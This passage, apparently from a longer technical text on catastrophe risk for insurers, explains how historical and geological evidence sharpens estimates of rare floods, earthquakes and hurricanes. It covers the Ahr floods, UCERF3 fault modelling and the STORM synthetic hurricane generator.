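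A long period without floods above a threshold can only lower an estimate of the tail, and it does so only when the threshold is near the flows of interest. The analyst would have learned very little here from an absence of floods above 5,000 m³/s.

### Bulletin 17C

The US federal guidance on flood frequency is the USGS's *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (Bulletin 17C, current version 2019). It represents each year by its lowest and highest possible flows. These are equal in a gauged year. If the flow stayed below the perception threshold, they range from zero to that threshold.

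The bulletin fits a log-Pearson type III distribution, a three-parameter curve for the logarithms of the flows, with a procedure called the expected moments algorithm. England and Farmer (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Bulletin 17C Flood Frequency*, describe it as a generalized method of moments, meaning that it matches the curve's mean, spread and skewness to those of the data. Years without a measured flow have no value to average, so the algorithm works in a loop:

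1. Estimate the mean, standard deviation and skewness from the floods with known flows.
2. For every other year, use the current curve to calculate the expected contribution of a flow somewhere in that year's range.
3. Recalculate the three statistics from all the years.
4. Repeat until they stop changing.

If the logarithms followed a normal distribution and the threshold lay two standard deviations above the mean, each quiet year would contribute 0.89 times the variance instead of the full variance. An unbroken run of hundreds of quiet years would therefore lower the estimated spread.

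More evidence does not always narrow the final range. Ryberg, Kolars and colleagues (2020), in *Flood-frequency estimation for very low annual exceedance probabilities*, tested methods on several rivers for the USGS. On the Escalante River, they found that adding paleofloods much larger than any gauged flood might increase the uncertainty in estimates of the rarest floods. This is probably because the gauged floods alone suggest a light tail, which gives narrow intervals, whereas a few huge floods make the fitted tail heavier, so small errors in ξ matter more. The narrower interval from the gauged floods alone was no safer, since the river had already produced floods that would have seemed very unlikely from that record.

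On another river, Cherry Creek, the same researchers confirmed an earlier finding that the generalized Pareto distribution suited very rare floods poorly.

### The Ahr before July 2021

The Ahr has unusually good evidence from before and after its July 2021 flood. Its average flow at Altenahr is about 7 m³/s. Before the flood, the official 100-year flow there was 241 m³/s, according to *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023), published in the local yearbook Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler. The state calculated this from gauge readings since the late 1940s, the highest of which was 236 m³/s in June 2016. For its map of an extreme flood, the state multiplied the 100-year flow by 1.26, which gives about 304 m³/s.

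Floods in the Ahr valley killed 64 people in 1804 and 57 in 1910, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Flooding in the Ahr Valley*. The regional government planned flood defences in the 1920s, but the expansion of the nearby Nürburgring race track delayed them, and they were never built.

Roggenkamp and Herget's estimates for floods on the Ahr before gauging are below. Their 1804 figure comes from flood marks at Dernau, downstream of Altenahr. *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser* (Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues, 2022) reduced the figure by 10% for use at Altenahr.

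| Flood | Best estimate at Altenahr (m³/s) | Range (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1804 | 1,090 | 850 to 1,440 |
| June 1888 | 280 | 230 to 360 |
| June 1910 | 500 | 410 to 630 |
| January 1918 | 240 | 190 to 300 |
| January 1920 | 170 | 140 to 220 |

Even the low end of the estimated flow for 1804 is more than three times the official 100-year flow. Roggenkamp and Herget warned in 2014 that ignoring these floods led to underestimating the danger. German technical guidance recommended including historical floods, but the rules for hazard maps did not require it. Collecting old flood marks and converting them into flows takes a lot of work, and on many rivers dams and straightened channels make the old flows hard to compare with modern ones.

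### July 2021 and the new estimates

On 14 July 2021, an average of 103 mm of rain fell on the Ahr's catchment in 24 hours, one and a half times the normal total for all of July. The river destroyed the gauge at Altenahr, which last transmitted a level of 5.75 m that evening, already two metres above its previous record. Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues (2022), in the state environment agency's report *Hochwasser im Juli 2021*, used flood marks to reconstruct a peak of about 10 m. The flood killed 134 people in the valley.

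A first reconstruction by Roggenkamp and Herget put the peak flow at 1,000 to 1,200 m³/s, and Berkler and colleagues put it at 750 to 1,000. To estimate how rare such a flood was, Vorogushyn and colleagues assumed a peak of 1,090 m³/s, the same as in 1804, and fitted a GEV first to the 74 gauged years from 1946 to 2019 and then to a longer series that included the five historical floods.

They built the longer series by resampling instead of using the likelihood above. They gave each historical flood a value from within its range and filled every other ungauged year with a flood drawn at random from the gauged ones below the perception threshold. They repeated this 10,000 times. They also started the series some years before 1804, because starting a record at its oldest known flood makes such floods look too frequent.

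| | Gauge only | With historical floods (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape ξ | 0.06 | 0.26 (about 0.1 to 0.4) |
| 100-year flow (m³/s) | 227 | 315 (269 to 365) |
| 1,000-year flow (m³/s) | 322 | 609 (465 to 795) |
| Return period of 1,090 m³/s (years) | Over 100 million | 8,663 (2,645 to 58,731) |

By interpolation between these values, the 250-year flow rises from about 265 to about 410 m³/s. The gauge-only curve fitted the 74 measured peaks very well, so checking the fit would not have revealed the problem.

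The second curve's upper tail still looks too light. It gives a flood of 1,090 m³/s a return period of 8,663 years, although two floods of about that size happened within 218 years. Vorogushyn and colleagues suspected that one distribution cannot describe both winter and summer floods on this river. Most yearly peaks come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910 and 2021 all came in summer. The many ordinary winter floods dominate the fit, much as small claims can distort an insurer's estimate of ξ.

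A mixed distribution deals with this by fitting summer and winter floods separately. If the two seasons are independent, the probability that the year's highest flow stays below x is F_summer(x) × F_winter(x), and the heavier summer tail dominates at high flows. Berkler and colleagues provisionally estimated the return period of the 2021 flood at 450 to 550 years with such a mixture, against about 850 years with a single GEV.

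The agency and Vorogushyn and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to the same historical floods, but the agency estimated a return period of 850 years for the 2021 flood and Vorogushyn and colleagues estimated 8,663. Although the agency assumed a slightly smaller peak of 1,000 m³/s, even that flow has a return period of about 6,000 years on Vorogushyn and colleagues' median curve. Most of the gap probably arises because the agency included the 2021 flood in its fit. Adding one extreme observation can therefore change the estimate about sevenfold, even in a series of more than 200 years.

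Other evidence supports the shorter return periods. Berkler and colleagues cite a World Weather Attribution study, which estimated that a given region of western Europe can expect similar rainfall about once in 400 years in today's climate. Sediments also support them. Sika (2026), in *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events*, reports that a team led by Leipzig University found layers from floods in 2021, 1910 and 1804, and from an earlier flood that it dated to about the end of the fifth century. An abstract of the same work, *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr River reveal recurring high magnitude flood events*, dates the earliest flood to about the sixth century.

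Four floods in 1,500 years is an average of one every 375 years, with a 95% range of about 150 to 1,400 years. Because the 1910 flood left a sediment layer, this rate applies to flows of roughly 500 m³/s and more. For that flow, the curve that includes historical floods gives a return period of about 500 years, and the gauge-only curve gives about 37,000 years. The sediment rate and the curve with historical floods agree partly because both include the floods of 1804 and 1910. If a flow of 1,090 m³/s had a return period of 8,663 years, the chance of two or more such floods in 1,500 years would be only 1.3%.

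The 100-year flow used for planning in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler has since been raised from 246 to 505 m³/s, after a first revision to 491, according to the town's *Präsentation Einwohnerversammlung* (2024), slides for a residents' meeting. According to the Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll 48. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of a parliamentary committee, engineers must design the valley's new bridges for the higher flow.

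### Changed valleys

Insurers need to know both an old flood's discharge and how high the same water would rise today, because losses depend on the water level. According to the University of Bonn (2021), the Ahr floods of 1804 and 2021 carried similar amounts of water, but the level was much higher in 2021 because the valley is more densely built up. Debris also blocked the bridges and held the water back. Berkler and colleagues estimate that the peak at Altenahr would have been 2 to 3 m lower without these blockages.

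Vorogushyn and colleagues ran the 1804 flow through a computer model of the present valley. The simulated flood covered nearly as much land as the 2021 flood and far more than the official map of an extreme flood, which had shown little danger to the built-up parts of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler. More than half of the people who died in the valley in 2021 had lived in that town. The simulated area was slightly smaller than the area flooded in 2021, partly because the model left out the blocked bridges.

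Changes in the channel also affect the estimated flows. Roggenkamp and Herget could not measure how the riverbed at Neuenahr had risen or sunk, so they used its modern shape for 1910. If the bed was higher then, the channel was smaller than they assumed and their flow estimate is too high.

### Missed floods, wrong thresholds and other climates

Counting years without a flood above the threshold gives a reliable bound only if no such flood was missed. In the 1,000-year example, a single missed flood would raise the upper bound on the annual probability from 0.30% to 0.47%, or once in about 210 years, so the 250-year flood could lie above the threshold. If floods left a lasting trace only half the time, the 940 years would count as 470, and the bound would be 0.57%, or once in 177 years.

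The Ahr sediments may well have gaps of this kind. They contain one large flood from the thirteen centuries or so before 1804 and three from 1804 on. The 2021 flood prompted the study, so it is left out of the following calculation. If the other three were equally likely to fall at any time in the 1,500 years before 2021, two or more would fall in the last 217 years only about 6% of the time. Deutschlandmuseum also reports that chronicles from the last 500 years record about 70 severe floods, with an especially destructive one every century. Some may have been too small to leave a layer, since Sika reports that the floodplain doesn't preserve small and medium floods. Later floods may also have washed older layers away.

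Errors in the threshold can matter as much as missed floods. If the quiet years in the example rule out only floods above 600 m³/s, instead of those above 500, the chance of a quiet 940 years under ξ = 0.3 rises from 0.04% to 1%. The quiet years are still strong evidence against the heavier tail, but almost thirty times weaker. An analyst can treat the threshold as uncertain and average over several possible values.

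Stationarity is the hardest assumption to check over a thousand years. European rivers have had flood-rich and flood-poor periods, and Vorogushyn and colleagues recommend checking which type of period a historical flood comes from before using it. If the old climate produced large floods half as often as today's does, each quiet year again counts as half a year, and the bound is the same 0.57%. The Leipzig team found no clear link between the Ahr's great floods and Central Europe's wider climate history, but with so few floods the team could have detected only a very strong link.

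### Hurricane sand in coastal lakes

Coastal storms leave a simpler trace in lakes behind beaches. Dark organic mud builds up slowly on the lake bed. A hurricane's surge can wash over the beach and spread sand across the bed, and mud then covers the sand. Researchers take a core from the bed and count the sandy layers. They identify these layers by measuring grain size and by burning small samples, because mud contains more organic matter than sand and so loses more weight. The perception threshold is the surge height needed to top the beach.

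A sand layer may come from a tsunami or wind rather than a storm surge. *Storm signals in coastal sediments*, a review of work in north-west Europe, calls for standard procedures so that researchers can compare sites reliably.

The longest records show that storm rates change over centuries. PreventionWeb's *5,700-year storm archive shows rise in tropical storms and hurricanes* describes a sediment core from the Great Blue Hole, a deep marine sinkhole off Belize. The researchers counted storm layers in 100-year windows and found a long-term rise in frequency, with more storms in warmer periods and fewer in colder ones around that trend. An insurer's records that start in 1900 cover only a small part of one such cycle. Because the layers include tropical storms as well as hurricanes, they are better evidence of how often storms occur than of how strong the worst ones are.

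Counts of intense hurricanes at any one place are small. Sediments from Louisiana's coastal plain contain traces of seven hurricanes of Category 3 or more in about 600 years, or one every 86 years, with a 95% range of 42 to 213 years. That range is much narrower than the 32 to 7,000 years estimated from New York's single storm of that strength, but an insurer would still pay very different prices for reinsurance at its two ends.

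Seven storms are too few to show whether the rate changed. At a constant rate of 1.2 a century, about 31% of centuries would have no such hurricane and 11% would have three or more, by chance. A century without sand at one lake doesn't show that the region was quiet either, since storms may have come ashore farther along the coast. As sea level rises or the beach wears down, weaker storms can also wash sand into the lake, so the count goes up even if the storms stay the same.

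Combining records from several lakes helps with both problems, as pooling does for river gauges. However, one hurricane can leave sand in two neighbouring lakes, and radiocarbon dates, with errors of several decades, often cannot show whether the two layers came from the same storm. Counting one storm twice would overstate the regional rate, while merging layers from different storms would understate it.

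## Earthquakes: fault slip rates and the seismic moment budget

Earthquakes, unlike hurricanes, build up in the ground in a way that scientists can measure. The two sides of a fault move past each other by millimetres or centimetres a year, but friction locks them together where they meet, so the rock on either side bends until the fault slips. Geologists estimate the long-term speed from streams and rock layers that the fault has offset, and satellite positioning measures the bending as it happens. The long-term speed puts a limit on how often large earthquakes can occur on average, even on a fault with none on record.

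### How much moment a fault accumulates

Seismologists measure an earthquake's size by its seismic moment,

M₀ = μ × A × D.

Here μ is the rigidity of the rock (its resistance to shearing), A is the area of fault that ruptured, and D is the average slip. Magnitude M puts the moment on a logarithmic scale:

M₀ = 10^(1.5M + 9.05) newton-metres (N·m).

One step in magnitude multiplies the moment by about 32, and half a step by 5.6.

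If the two sides of a fault move past each other at a long-term rate v, and all of that movement happens in earthquakes, the slip at every point on the fault must add up to vT over T years. The moments of all the earthquakes then add up to μAvT, or an average of μAv a year, where μ is the rigidity of the rock and A is the area of the fault. Seismologists call this balance between the accumulation and release of moment the moment budget.

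A fault 100 km long and 15 km deep has an area of 1.5 × 10⁹ m². If it slips 10 mm a year and the rigidity is 3 × 10¹⁰ pascals, it accumulates 4.5 × 10¹⁷ N·m of seismic moment a year. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake releases 3.5 × 10¹⁹ N·m, so the budget allows one about every 80 years. A magnitude 7.5 releases 2.0 × 10²⁰ N·m, which takes about 440 years to accumulate. Either schedule balances the budget, so the slip rate alone doesn't determine whether a damaging earthquake recurs more or less often than an insurer's 250-year return period.

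The seismic moment budget is a long-run average and does not show when the next earthquake will happen. *Kinematic Earthquake Sequences on Geometrically Complex Faults* (2023) tracks the budget separately for each small patch of a fault, adding moment between earthquakes and subtracting it when the patch slips. Some patches can run ahead of the long-term rate while others lag behind.

A long earthquake catalogue helps to show where a fault has released less moment than it has accumulated. *The slip deficit on the North Anatolian Fault* (2021) compares the moment accumulating around Turkey's Marmara Sea with the moment released by earthquakes above magnitude 6.5 over about 2,000 years, and finds a shortfall in the central part. It converts the shortfall into a magnitude using recurrence intervals of 250 to 400 years. On the example fault, 250 years of accumulation would supply a magnitude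 7.3 earthquake and 400 years a magnitude 7.5, so uncertainty about the interval changes the magnitude only slightly.

### The largest earthquake and the mix of sizes

The dimensions of a fault suggest how large its earthquakes can get. *Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, Version 3 (UCERF3)*, a 2014 report, uses three formulas relating magnitude to rupture area. The simplest is M = 4.2 + log₁₀(A), with A in square kilometres. If the whole example fault breaks at once, the three formulas give magnitudes of 7.3 to 7.4. The corresponding average slip is 2.3 to 3.5 m, which takes 230 to 350 years to accumulate at 10 mm a year.

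These formulas do not set a firm upper limit on magnitude. UCERF2, the previous California forecast, let magnitude vary for a given area with a standard deviation of 0.12, so a 7.5 on this fault would not be unusual. A rupture can also jump to a neighbouring fault and cause a larger earthquake than either fault could produce alone.

Smaller earthquakes use up part of the budget too. Across a large region, the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more usually follows the Gutenberg-Richter distribution, N = 10^(a − bM). In California b is very close to 1, so each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. Because each step also multiplies the moment by 32, the few largest earthquakes release most of the total. With b = 1 and a maximum magnitude M_max, balancing the budget gives

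N(M) = ½ × (yearly moment / moment of M_max) × (10^(M_max − M) − 1).

The table applies this to the example fault. The mixed row simplifies the mix that UCERF3 used for many faults, with two thirds of the moment in earthquakes of the maximum size and one third in a Gutenberg-Richter distribution.

| How the fault releases its moment | Years between M ≥ 6.7 | Years between M ≥ 7.0 | Years between M ≥ 7.5 |
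|---|---|---|---|
| Only magnitude 7.0 | 80 | 80 | Never |
| Only magnitude 7.5 | 440 | 440 | 440 |
| Gutenberg-Richter up to 7.5 | 170 | 410 | Never |
| Mixed, maximum 7.5 | 290 | 430 | 670 |
| Gutenberg-Richter up to 8.0 | 260 | 550 | 2,300 |

Raising the maximum magnitude from 7.5 to 8.0 makes magnitude 7 earthquakes rarer, because the largest earthquakes account for more of the moment. In the last three rows, the magnitude with a 250-year return period is between 6.6 and 6.8, so an insurer exposed only to this fault would get similar 250-year loss estimates from all three. At 1,000 years, the magnitude is 7.5 in the mixed row and about 7.2 in the two Gutenberg-Richter rows.

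### Trenches across faults

Dated ruptures show which of these schedules a fault has followed. A rupture that reaches the surface cuts the soil layers, and later sediment buries the cut. Geologists dig a trench across the fault, find the youngest layer the rupture cut and the oldest unbroken layer above it, and date both, usually by radiocarbon. The earthquake happened between the two dates.

Trenches miss many smaller earthquakes. The UCERF3 working group estimated that a trench reveals 6% to 14% of the magnitude 6.0 ruptures beneath it, but about 80% of the magnitude 7.0 ruptures.

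A trench also shows only the earthquakes that broke the fault at that point. By the simplest area formula, a magnitude 7.0 breaks about 42 km of the example fault and slips about 1.9 m. If the fault produced only such earthquakes, one would occur somewhere on it every 80 years, but a given trench would show one only every 190 years. If it produced only whole-fault ruptures, every trench would show one about every 290 years. Distinguishing these two patterns takes several trenches, with dates precise enough to show whether the same earthquake appears in more than one.

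The working group compiled earthquake rates for 31 sites in California. Average intervals between earthquakes range from 106 years at Wrightwood, on the San Andreas fault, to about 3,500 years on the Puente Hills fault under Los Angeles. Estimates are very uncertain at sites with few dated earthquakes. At Julian, on the Elsinore fault, the best estimate is about 3,250 years, with a 68% range of 1,800 to 18,700 years.

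### Slip without earthquakes

Some faults creep, or slip slowly without shaking the ground. Only slip that doesn't occur as creep builds up moment for earthquakes, so seismologists multiply the slip rate by a coupling coefficient between 0 and 1. If half of the example fault's slip were creep, a magnitude 7.5 would come every 890 years instead of every 440. Published coefficients for broad regions, estimated from ground movements, range from 0.2 to 1, which would put the example fault's interval anywhere from 440 to 2,200 years.

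Creep near the surface can also shrink the area that ruptures, which mainly makes earthquakes smaller rather than rarer. The UCERF3 group treated most creep this way because creep fades quickly with depth. For faults without creep data, the group reduced the area by 10%, roughly the average for faults with data. On the creeping section of the San Andreas in central California, it cut the slip rate by 80%, to 5 mm a year.

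### How UCERF3 combines the evidence

UCERF2 divided many faults into fixed segments and predicted more earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 to 7 than the record supports. For its successor, the working group cut California's faults into about 2,600 short pieces and listed every plausible rupture joining neighbouring pieces, including jumps of up to 5 km between faults. One of the successor's two fault maps has 253,706 such ruptures, compared with fewer than 8,000 in UCERF2.

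The unknowns are the yearly rates f_r of these ruptures. For each piece s, the slip from all ruptures must add up to the measured slip rate v_s:

Σ D_sr × f_r = v_s,

where D_sr is the slip on piece s in rupture r. A second set of equations matches the rates of earthquakes seen in trenches, after allowing for those a trench would miss. Others hold northern and southern California close to a Gutenberg-Richter distribution and keep each fault near a preferred mix of sizes. Solving for the rates from these constraints is called an inversion.

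The model has about 37,000 equations for more than 250,000 rupture rates, so many solutions fit equally well. The group searched for solutions by simulated annealing, a partly random method that gradually settles on a good fit. Each search gave meaningful rates to only about 4% of the ruptures, and the group averaged ten searches for each version of the model. Estimates of shaking barely depended on which solutions the searches found.

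The constraints sometimes conflict. On the Glen Ivy section of the Elsinore fault, the solution has 1.54 times the target slip rate but only 0.73 times the earthquake rate seen in trenches. The conflict was larger when the group tried giving every fault its own Gutenberg-Richter distribution. Matching the statewide earthquake count would then have required cutting slip rates by 25% to 63%, and the group gave that option no weight.

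The final model has 1,440 versions, which the group combined in a logic tree, a method of weighting competing expert choices (covered in a later section). Depending on the version, the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more is 6.5, 7.9 or 9.6. The choice of slip rates matters even more in some places. At one site on the western Garlock fault, the four slip-rate models imply 650, 870, 1,160 and 2,970 years between earthquakes. The table shows the averages for the whole state.

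| Magnitude at least | UCERF2 (years between) | UCERF3 (years between) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 7.5 | 53 | 52 |
| 8.0 | 680 | 500 |
| 8.2 | 10,000 | 2,400 |

In both models, California's 250-year earthquake has a magnitude of about 7.9. The change between models matters more for an insurer with a local portfolio. Around Northridge, the estimated interval between earthquakes at least as large as the 1994 one (magnitude 6.7) rose from about 90 to 280 years, although the faults there accumulate 19% more moment in the new model. The interval rose because long ruptures through several faults now use up moment that UCERF2 had assigned to moderate local earthquakes.

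Uncertain rates make the loss curve uncertain. Wong, Chen and Dong, in *Uncertainty Modeling for Disaster Loss Estimation*, estimated that the 95th percentile of a loss's exceedance probability can be 1.15 to 1.75 times the best estimate. A loss with a best estimate of 0.4% a year could then have a probability as high as 0.46% to 0.70%, which means expecting it every 143 to 217 years instead of every 250. The range was widest for the largest losses and for portfolios concentrated in one area.

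The US Geological Survey's 2023 national hazard model extended the inversion to faults across the western United States. Some versions of the model connect faults more than UCERF3 does and others less, and they cover a wider range of mixes of earthquake sizes on individual faults. Other researchers have simulated about a million years of California earthquakes from the physics of friction and used the results to adjust UCERF3's rates. Simulating that many years nearly eliminates simulation error, but the simulator still needs slip rates as inputs, and some of its differences from UCERF3 come from using different slip rates.

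### A century without large ruptures

By 2019, no earthquake had broken the ground for 100 years at any of 16 well-studied trench sites on California's main faults. The average interval between such earthquakes at those sites is 100 to 220 years, according to *The Current Unlikely Earthquake Hiatus at California's Transform Boundary Paleoseismic Sites* (2019), a conference abstract. In the full paper, Biasi and Scharer (2019) put the probability of such a gap at about 0.3%, assuming a Poisson process and allowing for earthquakes that appear at more than one site.

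The probability of the gap depends on how researchers combine the sites. Biasi and Scharer's 2018 abstract describes the gap as about three times the average interval for the combined sites. A Poisson process would produce a gap that long 5% of the time. *Does paleoseismology forecast the historic rates of large earthquakes* (2016) used seven records and found that century-long gaps occur 3% to 10% of the time, and that adding sites would lower the figure.

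In a 2014 talk called "Did Somebody Forget to Pay the Earthquake Bill?", reported by Eos, geophysicist David Jackson suggested that the gap could be ordinary chance if geologists had counted too many past earthquakes. If the true rate were half the trench estimate, the probability of such a gap would rise from 0.3% to about 5.5%, so overcounting could explain much of the puzzle. Systematic overcounting is unlikely, however, according to the 2016 study. A later analysis, reported in Temblor's *Some California faults may have longer recurrence intervals than thought*, allowed for doubtful and missed earthquakes. McPhillips, one of the researchers, concluded that neither matters much for many applications.

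Another possibility is that the faults do not act independently. Biasi and Scharer (2022), in *Physical models for the California transform fault system rupture hiatus*, considered whether slip comes in pulses that affect the whole plate boundary, as it may have done in Turkey during the twentieth century. Large earthquakes would then cluster in time, and an insurer could face several in a few decades after a long quiet period. We cannot tell from a single century-long gap whether the cause is clustering, chance or overcounting.

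UCERF3's earthquake rates on the southern San Andreas are already about 25% lower, on average, than the rates estimated from trenches. Field, Biasi and colleagues describe the model's time-dependent version in *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*. It assumes that the probability of a rupture falls after a large earthquake and rises again as strain rebuilds, so a long gap makes earthquakes more likely soon. They acknowledge that the data are too limited to confirm this theory for large earthquakes.

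### Geological slip rates and satellite measurements

Only about 150 of the roughly 350 fault sections in UCERF3 have a slip rate measured directly from geology. The working group therefore used four slip-rate models, one based on geology alone and three that also fit about 20 years of satellite positioning (GPS) data. Dividing the average slip per earthquake at a site by the site's slip rate gives an average interval between earthquakes to compare with the trench count. The table does this for three San Andreas sites.

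| Site | Trench count (years) | From geological slip rate (years) | From models that include GPS (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrizo | 115 | 110 | 117 to 147 |
| Wrightwood | 106 | 103 | 124 to 181 |
| Pallett Creek | 149 | 196 | 236 to 346 |

The geological rates agree better with the trench records at Wrightwood and Pallett Creek than the models that include GPS do. At Carrizo the geological rates are also close, but the best of the GPS models is slightly closer. This is limited support for the geological rates, because the sites lie on one fault and share some earthquakes, and the average slip at each comes from few events. The GPS data may also reflect a temporary slowdown that geological averages over thousands of years smooth out.

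Models that include GPS data imply that 2.76 to 2.85 × 10¹⁹ N·m of moment accumulates across California each year. The earthquakes in UCERF3 release an average of 2.15 × 10¹⁹ N·m a year, and the earthquake catalogue gives 2.29 × 10¹⁹. Most of the difference lies away from the mapped faults, and the working group could not explain it. If creep releases this extra moment, it adds nothing to insurers' losses. If magnitude 7.5 earthquakes released all of it, there would be an extra one about every 30 years, which would nearly triple UCERF3's rate of earthquakes that size or larger.

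### Subduction zones and the Jōgan tsunami

The largest earthquakes happen where one plate slides beneath another. *Tohoku earthquake* (2011) assumes that the average slip in such an earthquake is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ times the rupture length, or 10 m for a 400 km rupture. Plates converging at 80 mm a year would accumulate 10 m of slip in 125 years. If the largest earthquakes release only half of the moment, they occur every 250 years. The paper therefore criticises calculations that count only the largest earthquakes in the moment budget.

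*Seismogenic Potential of the Subduction Zone in Northern Chile* (2024) draws the maximum magnitude, b, the rate of moment accumulation and the share of moment released by background earthquakes from prior distributions instead of fixing them in advance. It then calculates the probability of each combination that balances the moment budget. Like the predictive distributions used for extreme values, this method carries the uncertainty in the parameters into the estimated rates.

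Geologists had found evidence of the largest earthquakes off north-eastern Japan before the magnitude 9 earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. A chronicle describes a great tsunami there in 869, the Jōgan tsunami, and geologists found the sand it left kilometres inland on the Sendai plain. Koji Minoura and his colleagues published this evidence in 2001, along with signs of earlier tsunamis. They estimated that such waves came every 800 to 1,100 years and warned that another could be due. Official forecasters still expected earthquakes of about magnitude 8 at most on that coast, which release about one thirtieth of the moment of a magnitude 9.

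## Generating synthetic hurricanes, and what the simulated years add

A fault's slip rate limits how often a great earthquake can strike, but no measurement in the ground does the same for hurricanes. Meteorologists do have records of storms across the whole North Atlantic, where about eleven form each year and most never come near a given city. Over the past few decades, researchers have used the tracks of all these storms to build generators, programs that simulate thousands of years of new storms, each from formation to decay. These synthetic storms make up the event set of a hurricane model.

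Hurricane generators help most on coasts that few recorded storms have struck. They do much less to reduce the uncertainty in estimates of a large insurer's 250-year loss, because every simulated year depends on the same few decades of observations.

### How STORM simulates a storm

*Generation of a global synthetic tropical cyclone hazard dataset using STORM* (Bloemendaal, Haigh and colleagues, 2020) describes a generator whose code and output anyone can use. It simulates tropical cyclones, the general name for hurricanes and typhoons, in every ocean basin except the South Atlantic, where too few form. The team started with the tracks of about 2,600 storms from 1980 to 2018, when satellite coverage was available, and they count this period as 38 years.

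For each simulated year, the program draws the number of new storms in each basin from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the recorded annual average, such as 10.8 in the North Atlantic and 2.0 in the North Indian Ocean. It then picks each storm's month and starting point at random, weighted by when and where past storms formed. The team counted past starting points in 5° by 5° boxes and smoothed the counts onto a finer grid, so a synthetic storm can begin where no recorded storm did if others began nearby.

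The storm then moves in three-hour steps. If x is its longitude, each step is

Δx_t = a₀ + a₁Δx_(t−1) + ε.

Statisticians call such an equation autoregressive, because each value depends on the one before. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are fitted, and the residual ε is a random draw with the same spread as the equation's errors for past storms. With made-up values of a₀ = −0.02 and a₁ = 0.95, a storm that has just moved 0.60° west moves another 0.59° west, plus or minus the random part. The equation for latitude has one extra term, which matters most near the equator. Each 5° band of latitude in each basin has its own coefficients, so storms can drift west in the tropics and turn north-east farther from the equator.

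Strength follows a similar rule for central pressure, which falls as a storm intensifies:

ΔP_t = c₀ + c₁ΔP_(t−1) + c₂e^(−c₃X) + ε.

X is the gap between the storm's pressure and the lowest pressure the sea temperature could support. When the gap is wide, the exponential term is close to zero. As the storm nears that limit, the term grows towards c₂, a positive number, and pushes the pressure back up, which caps the storm's intensity. A later section covers the theory behind the cap, but STORM estimates it mostly from data. For each 0.1°C step in sea temperature, the team took the largest pressure drop in the record and fitted a curve through these maxima. Adding a storm stronger than any since 1980 could therefore raise the cap.

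The program also limits each simulated pressure change to between the 1st and 99th percentiles of recorded changes. This excludes the fastest recorded pressure falls, although rapid intensification distinguishes the strongest storms.

A fitted formula converts pressure to wind speed. Once the storm's eye has been over land for nine hours, the wind decays along a curve that other researchers derived from US landfalls. A hurricane that comes ashore with winds of 100 knots (115 mph) has winds of about 47 knots after twelve hours, before an adjustment for its distance from the coast.

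The program draws the radius of maximum wind from a worldwide pool because some basins have too few measurements. This makes the simulated North Atlantic storms too small, with an average radius of 50 km compared with 70 km in the record. Storm size affects losses, as Hurricane Charley, with its narrow core, and Hurricane Ian, with its wide one, showed.

The team simulated 10,000 years, in runs of 1,000 years that took a few hours each, and produced more than 700,000 storms. They considered the simulated storms good enough for risk assessment because their averages fell within one standard deviation of the recorded averages. The table compares landfalls.

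| Basin | Storms forming per year, record | Landfalls per year, record | Landfalls per year, STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Pacific | 22.5 | 20.3 | 18.3 |
| Eastern Pacific | 14.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| South Indian | 12.3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| North Atlantic | 10.8 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| South Pacific | 9.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| North Indian | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

One standard deviation is a lenient test because it measures how much single years vary, and a 38-year average varies far less. The yearly number of North Atlantic landfalls has a standard deviation of 5.6, so its 38-year average has a standard error of about 0.9. STORM's average is 2.2 too low, more than twice that standard error.

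STORM's seasons may also be too regular in the North Atlantic. The recorded counts there have a dispersion statistic φ of about 0.4, which suggests clustering but is less than two standard errors above zero. STORM draws its counts from a Poisson distribution, for which φ is zero. Bloemendaal and colleagues also warn that the 10,000 simulated years represent average conditions between 1980 and 2018 and leave out swings that last decades.

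### Running a physical model along each track

A regression on past storms is least reliable where few storms have passed. *A Statistical Deterministic Approach to Hurricane Risk Assessment* (Emanuel, Ravela and colleagues, 2006) replaced the regression with a physical simulation. The method draws starting points from the historical record, generates a track from each one, and runs a simplified hurricane model along the track.

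Comparing two track generators tests how far the results depend on the method. One moves the storm in random six-hour steps that depend on its last step, its position and the season. The other generates random winds with the same monthly averages and variability as the real atmosphere and uses them to move the storm. The storm's velocity is 80% of the wind at about 1.5 km altitude plus 20% of the wind at about 10 km, plus a constant drift of 2.5 m/s towards the pole.

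The intensity model treats the storm as a symmetrical vortex over a simple ocean. Its inputs are the ocean's temperature at different depths, the strongest wind the conditions could support, and the wind shear (the change in wind with height). Strong shear weakens a hurricane, and so does the cold water its own winds stir up. With the wind-driven tracks, the method uses past storms for little more than where and how often hurricanes form. The rest comes from measurements of the atmosphere and ocean, which exist even where hurricanes are rare.

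With each method, the team generated 3,000 tracks that passed within 100 km of downtown Miami, where the record they used had 29 storms. Both sets gave similar wind probabilities, which matched the record as far as 29 storms allow a comparison. Among the worst 30 storms in each set, some on the random-step tracks reached Miami from west of south, but none on the wind-driven tracks did. The winds that carry a storm from that direction probably also bring strong shear. The random-step method leaves out this connection because it generates shear separately from the track.

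Near Boston, with 27 recorded storms, the two methods differed widely on weak storms and less on strong ones. The strongest storm on the wind-driven tracks had winds of 84 knots (97 mph). This may be too low, because hurricanes so far north often interact with ordinary weather systems, and the intensity model represents that interaction only by adding the storm's forward speed to its winds.

The Columbia HAZard model (CHAZ) falls between STORM and the MIT method. It forms storms where the environment favours them and moves them with the winds, but it calculates their intensity by regression on wind shear, humidity and the maximum intensity the environment could support.

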